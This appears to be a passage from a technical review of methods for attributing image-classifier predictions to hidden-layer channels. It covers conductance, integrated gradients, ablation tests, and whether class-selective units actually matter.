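where y is the target. The path runs through the images x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. (This α is unrelated to Grad-CAM's weight.) In practice, people compute the gradient at a limited number of blends, usually between 20 and 300 according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

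The pixels' scores add up to y(x) − y(x′), the difference between the target's value for the photograph and for the baseline. This property is called completeness. At each small step along the path, the change in the target equals the sum, over pixels, of the gradient times the pixel's change. Adding these terms over all steps and pixels gives the total change in the target. Each pixel's score is the sum of its own terms, so the scores add up to the same total.

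There are three main ways to carry this idea over to a hidden layer, and two of them, internal influence and layer integrated gradients, have already come up. As a channel score, internal influence is

Σ ∫ g dα

where the integral from 0 to 1 is just the average over the blended images. Like the plain gradient, it leaves out the size of the activations.

For layer integrated gradients, with a′ as the activation for the baseline and a as the activation for the photograph, the score is

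Σ (a − a′) × the average of g along the straight line from a′ to a

Conductance keeps the integration path in image space and uses the activations that occur along it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it as the flow of integrated gradients through a unit. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each unit in the layer, so its integrated-gradients score splits into one part per unit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) indexes these parts by pixel and unit. Summing them over units gives a pixel's integrated gradient, and summing them over pixels gives a unit's conductance. The conductances in any one layer therefore have the same total as the integrated gradients, y(x) − y(x′).

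Working out every pixel's share is slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it is also unnecessary, because the pixel terms for a unit combine into the rate at which its activation changes along the path. The conductance of a channel is then

Σ ∫ g·(da/dα) dα

and a program can compute it in a few steps.

1. Make a series of blends between the baseline and the photograph.
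2. Run each blend through the network and record the channel's activations.
3. Backpropagate from the target to the layer, to get the gradient at each position for each blend.
4. Multiply each gradient by the change in activation since the previous blend, and add up over blends and positions.

Conductance and layer integrated gradients often agree, but they can divide the credit differently. Suppose the target is y = z₁·z₂, with both channels at 0 for the baseline and 1 for the photograph. Layer integrated gradients raises both channels at the same rate and gives each a score of 1/2. But suppose that, as the image changes, the first channel rises as α and the second as α². The first channel's conductance is then the average of α², which is 1/3, and the second's is the average of α·2α, which is 2/3. The first channel scores lower because it does more of its rising early, when the second is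 still low and raising the first changes the product little. Both methods give scores that add up to 1, the change in the target.

### Saturation, overshoot and the wrong sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues use three tiny networks to show how the simpler scores can fail. Each has one input x, one hidden unit with activation z, and an output y. The baseline is x = 0, where all three networks output 0.

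Gradient × activation can give a saturated unit a score of 0 even when the whole output depends on it. Let z = 2x and y = min(z, 1), with x = 1, so the activation z is 2 and the output y is 1. The output stopped rising when z reached 1, so a small change to z has no effect. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient × activation. Conductance adds up the gradient times the change in z along the path from the baseline, as z goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that path, while z rises by 1, and 0 for the rest, so the conductance is 1.

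Gradient × activation can overshoot the output. Let z = x and y = max(z − 1, 0), with x = 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient × activation is 1.1, which is 11 times the output. The score includes the whole activation, although the first 1.0 only brought the unit up to the threshold. Conductance counts only the part above the threshold and gives 0.1.

Internal influence can give a unit the wrong sign. Suppose a unit computes z = −x and the output is y = z. As x goes from 0 to 1, the unit lowers the output from 0 to −1. The gradient of y with respect to z is 1 all along this path, so internal influence is +1. Conductance multiplies that gradient by the change in z, which is −1, and gives −1.

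| Example | Output | Activation | Plain gradient | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overshoot | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Wrong sign | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

(The paper prints max instead of min in the saturation example and puts x just below 1 in the overshoot example, but the failures it describes need min and an x just above 1.)

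Smooth functions can saturate too. Sarpong and Commey give the example y = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output is 0.993 but gradient × input is 0.034.

The wrong-sign problem can also occur in image classifiers. Their activations are usually zero or positive, but a channel's activation can still fall along the path. If a channel has activation 3 on the black image and 1 on the photograph, and the gradient is 1 throughout, internal influence is +1 and conductance is −2. Gradient × activation is also +1, because it compares the channel's activation with zero instead of with its activation on the black image.

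These examples show that the simpler scores can be badly wrong, but they are an easy test for conductance. Each layer has only one unit, so any score with the completeness property must equal the output. With hundreds of channels, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and how to divide that sum among the channels is open to dispute, as the 1/3 and 2/3 above illustrate.

### Choices that change the ranking

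Even after picking a formula, a researcher has to settle several things that can change which channel comes out on top.

Changing the target from "sports car" to "sports car" minus "convertible" can reverse the ranking of two channels. Suppose one channel contributes 4 to the "sports car" logit and 4 to "convertible", while another contributes 2 and −1. The first channel ranks higher for "sports car", but for "sports car" minus "convertible", the first scores 0 and the second scores 3. We can subtract the scores because gradient × activation, integrated gradients and conductance are all linear in the target.

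Shrikumar and colleagues use the top class's logit minus the average logit over all classes as the target. A channel that adds 5 to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, and subtracting the average gives it a score of zero. Using the class's probability p as the target has a similar effect, but the gradient of p includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This factor is the same for every channel, so it doesn't change the ranking within one photograph, but it makes the photographs with the highest probabilities count least when scores are averaged over a whole class.

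Melander and colleagues use the highest logit for each photograph as the target, so the researcher doesn't have to name a class in advance. Their code can also use the sum of the few highest logits or the entropy of the output, which measures how unsure the network is.

The baseline is the input the photograph is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use the product y = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) to show how the scores depend on it. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes. Both results are correct for their baselines. In a hidden layer, a channel whose activation is the same at every point on the path from the black image to the photograph has a conductance of zero, even if the network depends on it heavily. Sarpong and Commey think a black image is almost always a poor baseline for photographs,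 since black pixels can be evidence, and they prefer a blurred or average image.

Leino and colleagues compared influence scores for single photographs with scores averaged over a whole class. They switched off units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, most influential first, and recorded how quickly the class output fell. It fell almost as fast when they ranked the units by class average as when they ranked them separately for each photograph. The gap was larger for pixels, as expected, because a feature such as a wheel can be anywhere in the frame. Averages can still hide a channel that matters a lot. For example, a channel that adds 3 to the logit on half the photographs and subtracts 3 on the other half has an average of zero.

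The same cancellation happens between positions. If a channel contributes +5 in one part of a photograph and −4.8 in another, its signed total is 0.2, while the sum of absolute values is 9.8. Melander and colleagues found that channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones in the early layers of ResNet-50, and that this link weakened in later layers. A signed total is therefore more likely to understate a channel's activity in early layers. Summing absolute values avoids this, but it doesn't show which channels counted against the prediction.

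### Testing the scores against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues also made an early comparison of the scores on GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, using the logit of the predicted class as the target. For each of 100 validation photographs, they picked the ten channels with the highest conductance and ablated each one in turn by setting its bias so low that it could never fire. The drop in the logit was the channel's ablation score. They did the same for the other scores and measured how closely each correlated with the ablation scores.

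They then did much the same with 100 inputs on a text classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Its 256 convolutional filters respond to runs of three to six words.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, GoogLeNet | Correlation with ablation, review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

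Activation alone barely predicted the effect of ablation. Internal influence correlated negatively with that effect, which is an example of the wrong-sign problem in a real network. The sign is wrong because the formula for internal influence leaves out the change in the input, and this classifier represents words with mostly negative numbers.

Gradient × activation came first on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours it. The test removes one channel at a time, which is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so both can miss channels that matter when another channel can make up for their loss. Suppose y = min(z₁ + z₂, 1) and both channels are at 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so ablation and gradient × activation both score each channel 0. Removing both channels takes the output to 0. Conductance gives each channel 1/2, which would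 count against it in the test.

A second experiment removed several channels together. On average, ablating 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of the 5,484 considered, was enough to change GoogLeNet's prediction. Only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than 10, and the most any photograph needed was 16. Ablating the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 photographs. The paper doesn't give the equivalent figure for gradient × activation, which would be the most useful comparison.

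The third experiment concerned whole classes. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, types of water vessel, and two random sets. For each label they used about 30 photographs to score the channels and about 20 for testing. They kept the few channels with the highest total score for any label, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell the five labels apart using only those channels. Guessing would give 20%. The accuracy over all four sets was:

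| Score used to choose channels | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

Conductance did best at every size, although its lead over gradient × activation shrank to about three points with 20 channels. The sets are small enough that one photograph changes a set's score by about a point, and for water vessels internal influence was slightly ahead with 15 channels. The experiment also measures something a little different from importance, because a channel can distinguish meerkats from cheeseburgers very well without the network relying on it to do so.

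The chosen channels seemed to make sense. One chosen for meerkats also had high conductance on a photograph of a titi, a small monkey, and one chosen for cheeseburgers had high conductance on a bagel. Other channels, including one for glare and one for red regions, mattered for several unrelated labels. In the review classifier, nearly every filter pushed consistently towards either positive or negative sentiment across about 4,000 examples, and a few seemed to specialise in negations such as "not bad".

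Together, the experiments support using gradient × activation for a first ranking of channels on one photograph, since it takes little compute, and conductance when saturation is likely or the aim is to characterise a class.

### Is the extra computation worth it?

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the ablation test to 100 photographs partly because conductance was slow to compute. Shrikumar and colleagues' version is simpler but still needs a backward pass for every step along the path. They tested whether this extra computation gave better scores on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, reset them all to those values, and compared the change in the target with the sum of the neurons' scores.

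Conductance was no better than multiplying a single gradient by the difference in activation. Their average errors differed by less than 1% in both layers, although conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps and the single-gradient score took 14 seconds. Shrikumar and colleagues caution against relying on the faster score elsewhere, because saturation can make it inaccurate.

The best result came from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes differences from a reference activation back through the network instead of gradients. It cut the error by about 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second, and took 15 seconds. But the test covers only one small network, and Shrikumar is one of DeepLIFT's inventors. A theoretical drawback of DeepLIFT is that two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores if their internal structure differs.

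### Newer paths and channel weights

The 2017 paper on integrated gradients argued that its method was the only one of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable requirements, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions of the claim, each of which singles out integrated gradients using a somewhat different list of requirements. One list consists of linearity, completeness, a score of zero for any input the function does not depend on, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. These results concern scores for inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim that conductance is the only reasonable choice for hidden units.

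Other paths also satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. In the example y = z₁·z₂, raising the first channel fully before the second gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, and the opposite order reverses the scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses a path to reduce noise. The usual straight path adds fine texture and noise at the same rate as large shapes, and networks can react erratically to the texture and noise. This method uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to break the difference between the photograph and the baseline into simple patterns, and adds the largest patterns first. Its pixel maps are cleaner and did better than those of other path methods on several datasets. Kim and colleagues prove that each stage of the path is the best approximation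 to the photograph at its level of complexity, but they note that this doesn't guarantee faithful scores.

Most work on Grad-CAM has tried to find better channel weights. Grad-CAM++ adds higher-order derivatives to the average. Ablation-CAM removes each channel in turn and weights it by the relative drop in the class score. Score-CAM masks the photograph with each channel's activation map and weights the channel by the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't need gradients, but they require a separate run of the network for every channel, which means 1,024 runs for GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer.

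In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) object that averaging gradients over positions lets positive and negative values cancel. A channel with gradients of +1 and −1 has a Grad-CAM weight of 0. They add up squared gradients instead, which gives 2, and call the total E. They also compute Q, which measures how quickly the gradients themselves change near the photograph, weighted by the activations. The channel's weight is approximately

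(1 + λQ/E)^(−p)

where the method sets λ and p separately for each image. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, a channel with Q = 0 has a weight of 1, and one with Q three times as large as E has a weight of 0.5. The idea is to trust a channel less when its gradient is a poor guide to what a larger change would do. Sahar and colleagues stress that this weight isn't a measure of importance by itself, since the gradients enter the heatmap separately. Their tests, like most in this line of work, concern the quality of the heatmap, so they offer only indirect evidence about which channels mattered.

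Melander and colleagues tested channel scores more directly. They computed integrated gradients for the hidden layers of ResNet-50, with ten steps along the path, and summed each channel's contributions over positions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to find groups of channels that tended to contribute together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the group most closely associated with the class and either removed the group's main channels or kept only those. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected.

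When the same procedure was run on activations instead of contributions, more channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognising a class. Since only the starting numbers differed, this is good evidence that contributions identify the relevant channels better than activations do. It doesn't settle which contribution score is best, because the main comparison was with activations. The advantage over activations also held in a vision transformer, with image patches treated as positions and hidden dimensions as channels, although removing channels had less effect there overall.

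## Are the channels with the clearest meaning the ones that matter?

Channels that nobody can describe may matter as much as those with a clear meaning, even if training tends to give clear pictures to channels that the network uses. The best-known experiments, from 2018, found that easily described channels are no more important than the rest, and sometimes less. Later work mostly supports this for the early and middle layers when importance is measured by the effect on overall accuracy. Easily described channels often matter more than others near the output, or when importance is measured by the effect on accuracy for particular classes.

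### Class selectivity

To compare thousands of channels, researchers need a number for how clear a channel's meaning is. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience. They average a channel's activation over all positions and over all test images of a class, which gives one mean per class. The class selectivity index is

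(highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

It is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class, and 1 if it responds to one class only.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, deer and horses. A channel that detects fur might have a mean activation of 6 on those four classes and 0 on the other six. Its highest class mean is 6 and its mean over the other nine classes is 18/9 = 2, so its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A channel that responds only to cats scores 1, and so does a channel that responds only to a texture with no name that appears only in photographs of ships. The index therefore measures how closely a channel's responses match the class labels, which is only a rough guide to how easily a person could describe its picture. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not test selectivity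 for features such as fur. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information about many classes, and the results were similar.

### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They fixed the activation of one unit, or one whole channel in a convolutional network, at zero for every test image and measured how much the network's loss rose. The loss, which training minimises, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

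They compared selectivity with importance using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the units in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. For the digits network it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. For the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing a highly selective channel did no more damage than removing an unselective one.

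Selectivity also did not track the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights. Engineers often use this sum to decide which channels to delete when shrinking a network, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, call it one of the best signals of a channel's importance.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which find the input that most activates a single unit, including activation maximisation, may mislead people about how networks work. They also suggested that selective units might harm a network. Part of their evidence was that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations and tends to improve accuracy, makes units less selective. This evidence is indirect, since batch normalisation changes many other things.

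### Accuracy on individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but they also measured the change in accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing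 the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's activations into a set of random directions and removed those one at a time. Removing single units damaged particular classes more than removing random directions did, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

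The more selective a unit was, the larger the drop in its worst-hit class tended to be. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well each unit's activation matched regions that people had labelled with one of 1,198 visual concepts, which is closer to what a clear picture conveys. That measure was also related to the largest class drop, but less strongly, possibly because a concept such as "wheel" helps identify many classes. A simple classifier trained on such measures identified the worst-hit class for about 38% of units in networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

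Barrett and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original study, accept the result but describe the relationship as fairly weak. The correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop is about −0.22, which is negative because drops are recorded as negative numbers. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add that the class that suffers is not always the one the unit is selective for.

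The class-level result is more relevant than the average for explaining a prediction. A picture of a bed is a reasonable hint that the channel matters for bedrooms, but many selective units turn out to be unimportant, and the picture doesn't show whether this channel is one of them.

A similar experiment on language had mixed results. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a simple classifier to predict a word's part of speech from activations inside a translation network, and ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. Some neurons were easy to describe, such as one that responded to the names of months and another that responded to negations like "no" and "neither".

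They also ranked the neurons without considering meaning, by training several translation networks on different data and favouring neurons that had a close match in another network. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered the translation score (BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing neurons in order of their linguistic importance lowered the score by an amount in between. The neurons tied to grammar did matter, but the ranking that ignored meaning was better at finding the important ones.

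### Comparing layers, and units that back each other up

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing units across layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small fully connected networks on three image datasets, then removed units cumulatively in order of how informative each unit's activation was about the class. When they ranked units across the whole network, the informative ones seemed to matter little more than the others, or even less. When they ranked units within a single layer, removing the most informative ones generally did more damage than removing units at random.

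This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Units in later layers are more selective, but removing them does less damage. Suppose an early layer has two units with selectivity 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points. A late layer has two units with selectivity 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units the rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is −0.6.

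Pooling the layers probably doesn't explain all of the original result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found that the positive relationship within layers was weak in networks trained with it. Both results may be right for the networks tested.

Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively because networks are often redundant. In one layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify at all, so removing any one of them would have looked harmless.

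Units can also matter without being selective. Suppose two units can each be on or off, and an image belongs to class A when exactly one is on. Each unit is on equally often for both classes, so each has a selectivity of 0, but the network can't tell the classes apart without both. Any ranking based on what single units respond to would put these two last.

The size of the drop also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues chose zero after finding that the unit's average activation caused a larger drop in CIFAR-10 networks. In a few of Amjad and colleagues' networks, the average caused a slightly smaller drop. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that setting registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, to zero exaggerates how much the network depends on what they contain.

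### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos point out a deeper limit of ablation. It removes a unit from a network whose training assumed that the unit would be there, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They tested this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective channels, and a positive α rewards them. The extra term applied to every convolutional layer, and 20 networks were trained for each setting.

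| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | About 10 times lower | Fell by about 1% |

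Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 in ResNet18 lowered accuracy more and more. Rewarding selectivity was worse, since even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy, and a large one cut ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

A network might avoid the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several channels, so that no single channel is selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. The highest selectivity they could recover in those layers hardly changed, perhaps because the layers are so close to the output.

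These experiments show that a network can classify well with few class-selective channels. They don't show that an ordinary network doesn't rely on its selective channels, because a network trained under the penalty may have learned a different solution. The networks tested may also rely on channels that detect fur or wheels, which can have a clear picture but only moderate class selectivity.

If selective channels are mostly unnecessary, it is odd that networks keep learning them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training photographs) on ImageNet. Selectivity jumped in all four of the network's main blocks of layers during the first epoch. It then fell back over the next few epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

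The researchers removed channels progressively, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the fully trained network, random removal did more damage in the first three blocks, while removing the most selective channels first did more in the last block. In the earlier blocks, removing selective channels did more damage during the first epochs of training than it did later, but still less than random removal.

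Timing mattered just as much when they penalised selectivity in the first three blocks. A strong penalty from the start of training clearly lowered final accuracy, while the same penalty from the end of the first epoch had little effect. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network behaves almost like a single linear layer at the start of training, so all its layers learn crude shortcuts to the labels together. The selective channels left in the middle layers would then be remnants of that phase.

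This weakens the argument that if a channel gives a clear picture, the network must currently use it. A channel may have been shaped by training when later layers depended on it, then kept much of its selectivity after they came to depend on it less. The evidence comes mainly from one architecture, so it isn't certain that the middle layers of GoogLeNet, where many published pictures come from, behave the same way.

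### Two ways of choosing neurons for one photograph

All of these experiments measure importance over many images. In *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) chose neurons for one photograph at a time, in a version of VGG-16 trained to tell whether a photograph contains a person. They made 50 noisy copies of each photograph by multiplying each pixel by a random number close to 1, and ran the copies through the network.

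They then ranked the neurons in two ways. Activation–output correlation gives the highest rank to neurons whose activation most closely tracks the network's output across the copies, which they took as a sign of influence. Activation precision gives the highest rank to neurons that respond strongly and vary least. All the copies show the same scene, so a neuron that has learned a general feature should respond to each in the same way.

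Lengerich and colleagues compared the influential neurons with those that have general features by dividing the number of neurons in both groups by the number in at least one. If each group has five neurons and three are in both, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. The overlap grew during training as the classifier became more accurate. They take this as a sign that the two groups become the same in a good network, and propose that a mismatch could reveal features that the network is weighting badly.

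They also cut out the patches of each photograph that the chosen neurons responded to, and trained a small classifier on them. With five patches per photograph, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on patches from the precision method and about 71% on patches from the correlation method. With 20 patches, it reached 90% for the precision method and 93% for the correlation method.

Lengerich and colleagues' result is weak evidence that clear meaning and influence go together. A neuron can activate steadily under small amounts of noise without having a describable meaning, and its activation can correlate with the output without causing the output to change. They did not remove any neurons to check whether the output changed. They also used deconvolution to locate the patches, and Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that the pictures it produces depend more on the photograph than on the chosen unit.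 The patches may therefore reveal little about the neurons.

### Newer networks

The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a more convincing experiment. If a network needs curve detectors, removing a unit selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective units. Researchers would also remove directions that represent curves through a combination of units. If that lowers accuracy more, the network relies more on the combination than on any single unit.

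*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) uses part of this design, applying ablation to a general-purpose audio model. Removing the neurons specific to a class affected classification more than removing random ones, much as with the bed unit. But accuracy on the music genres "country" and "pop" improved, possibly because the model had relied too heavily on those neurons.

Other studies describe units and test them in separate steps. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) takes features that a sparse autoencoder found in a vision transformer, collects the nine image patches that activate each one most, and has a vision-language model caption them. It then sets the five most active features for an image to zero and measures the effect on the network's later processing. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) works in the opposite order, first selecting the 50 units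 with the largest estimated effect on a class logit and then measuring how selective they are. Starting with the important units seems better for explaining a decision, because it doesn't leave out units that matter but are hard to describe.

The results from 2018 are still the usual reference for convolutional networks. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues among the most closely related studies. It tests whether large weights indicate importance, as engineers tend to assume.

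In vision transformers, too, what a unit represents can differ from what it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a transformer trained to count objects. The transformer has one token for each image patch and a CLS token, from which it computes its answer. In the middle layers, a simple classifier could barely recover the count from the tokens for the objects, but altering those tokens strongly changed the answer. The CLS token, by contrast, contained a readable count in the middle layers, but altering it affected the answer only in the final layers.

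Melander and colleagues found a similar split in the late layers of another vision transformer, ViT-B. Activations there represented the class better than those in earlier layers, but the most strongly active features tended to work against the correct class.

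## How are influential channels found and then shown?

To explain a single prediction, researchers usually score every channel in a layer and then look at pictures of the few with the highest scores. For one photograph and one output, the steps are:

1. Choose the target, such as the "Labrador retriever" logit or the difference between two logits.
2. Choose a hidden layer.
3. Run the photograph through the network, backpropagate from the target to that layer, and compute one score per channel.
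4. Sort the channels by score and keep the top few. To see what counted against the target, keep the most negative ones too.
5. Show each remaining channel's picture, which can be a synthesised image, its top-activating photographs or both.
6. Lay each channel's activation heatmap over the photograph to show where it fired.

Step 5 is slow, but its pictures don't depend on the photograph or the target, so a program can make all 528 for GoogLeNet's 14 × 14 block once and store them. Explaining a new photograph with gradient × activation then takes one forward and one backward pass.

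Suppose a channel has a score of 1.2 for a photograph of a dog, its visualisation shows floppy ears, and its heatmap is bright beside the dog's head. The conclusion that the network detected a floppy ear there, and that this raised the logit by about 1.2, combines three separate measurements and fails if any of them is misleading.

### What each choice costs

Using the difference between two logits as the target removes channels that support both classes equally, but the result applies only to that pair of classes.

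Choosing a layer involves a trade-off between accurate scores and informative pictures. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) scored groups of channels at several depths of ResNet-50, then removed the groups in order of importance and recorded how the class score changed. The scores were more faithful in layers nearer the output. They prove that gradient × activation and integrated gradients give the best possible order of removal in the last hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations.

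Late layers have a coarse grid, and their units can be so close to the label that they explain little. In an example from *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026), the units that matter for a school bus respond to blue and to grid patterns in early layers, to wheels and windows in middle layers, and to school buses in late layers. Saying that the network answered "school bus" because a school-bus detector fired doesn't help much. Middle-layer units are more useful because they respond to parts of the object, but their scores are only estimates.

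Choosing how many channels to keep is also difficult. Keeping a fixed number gives a list that is easy to read but may leave out most of the effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead keeps the units that together explain 80% of the effect on the final logit. Suppose ten channels contribute 0.4 each to a logit and another 400 contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 8. The top ten explain only half of that total, and reaching 80% takes 250 channels, which is more than a reader will look at.

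Percentages are also hard to interpret when large positive and negative scores cancel. If three channels contribute +5, +3 and −6, the total is 2, and the first channel accounts for 250% of it.

### The Labrador's floppy ear

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was an early and influential demonstration of the whole procedure. Its interfaces first replace each channel's index with its synthesised image. For any position in a photograph, they then show the images of the channels that fired there, strongest first. Olah and colleagues call this a semantic dictionary.

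They prefer pictures to verbal labels because words lose detail. For instance, "floppy ear" can't distinguish between GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear channels. Other patterns have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

Olah and colleagues say that feature visualisations show what the network detects but not why it made a decision, so they add attribution, using gradient × activation. They say the exact method doesn't matter for their purposes and could easily be replaced. That is true of the interface design, but a different method can select different channels to display, which may change the explanation a reader receives.

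Olah and colleagues first apply attribution to positions, adding up the contributions of all channels at each point in the grid. They do this for all 1,000 logits and compress the results into colours, so regions that support different classes look different. GoogLeNet's pooling layers make the gradient noisy because they pass it back only to the largest value in each window. For these maps, the researchers instead share the gradient among the values in proportion to their size and cancel out the remaining checkerboard patterns. This makes the maps cleaner than the true gradient would, but they describe a slightly altered calculation.

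Unlike a map of positions, attribution to channels shows which detector mattered at each point. The interface shows pictures of the channels that contributed most, and pointing at one brings up its heatmap and the classes it supports most. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a reader can find a floppy-ear channel, see that it supports the label, and see where it fired.

Clicking on a channel makes it the new target. The program then ranks the channels in a lower layer by how much they contributed to the target, and the channels in a higher layer by how much the target supports them. Olah and colleagues consider attribution between adjacent layers reliable because the relationship between them is essentially linear. Over longer distances, they found attribution from high-level channels to the output much more consistent than attribution from pixels, though they report this as their experience,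 not as a measurement.

The article opens with an interface for comparing two possible labels for one photograph. It shows the channels of the 14 × 14 × 528 block, filters them by their attribution to the two classes, and displays a heatmap when the reader points at a channel. This is almost exactly the six-step procedure. Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative, and they do not remove the displayed channels to check whether the prediction changes.

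They also point out that many channels affect the output slightly, and that examining all of them would take hours for one photograph. Adding up each channel's effect over positions shortens the list but loses the location, and knowing where a floppy-ear channel fired is more informative than knowing only that it helped. Keeping every position separate would mean looking at tens of thousands of neurons.

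### Grouping channels

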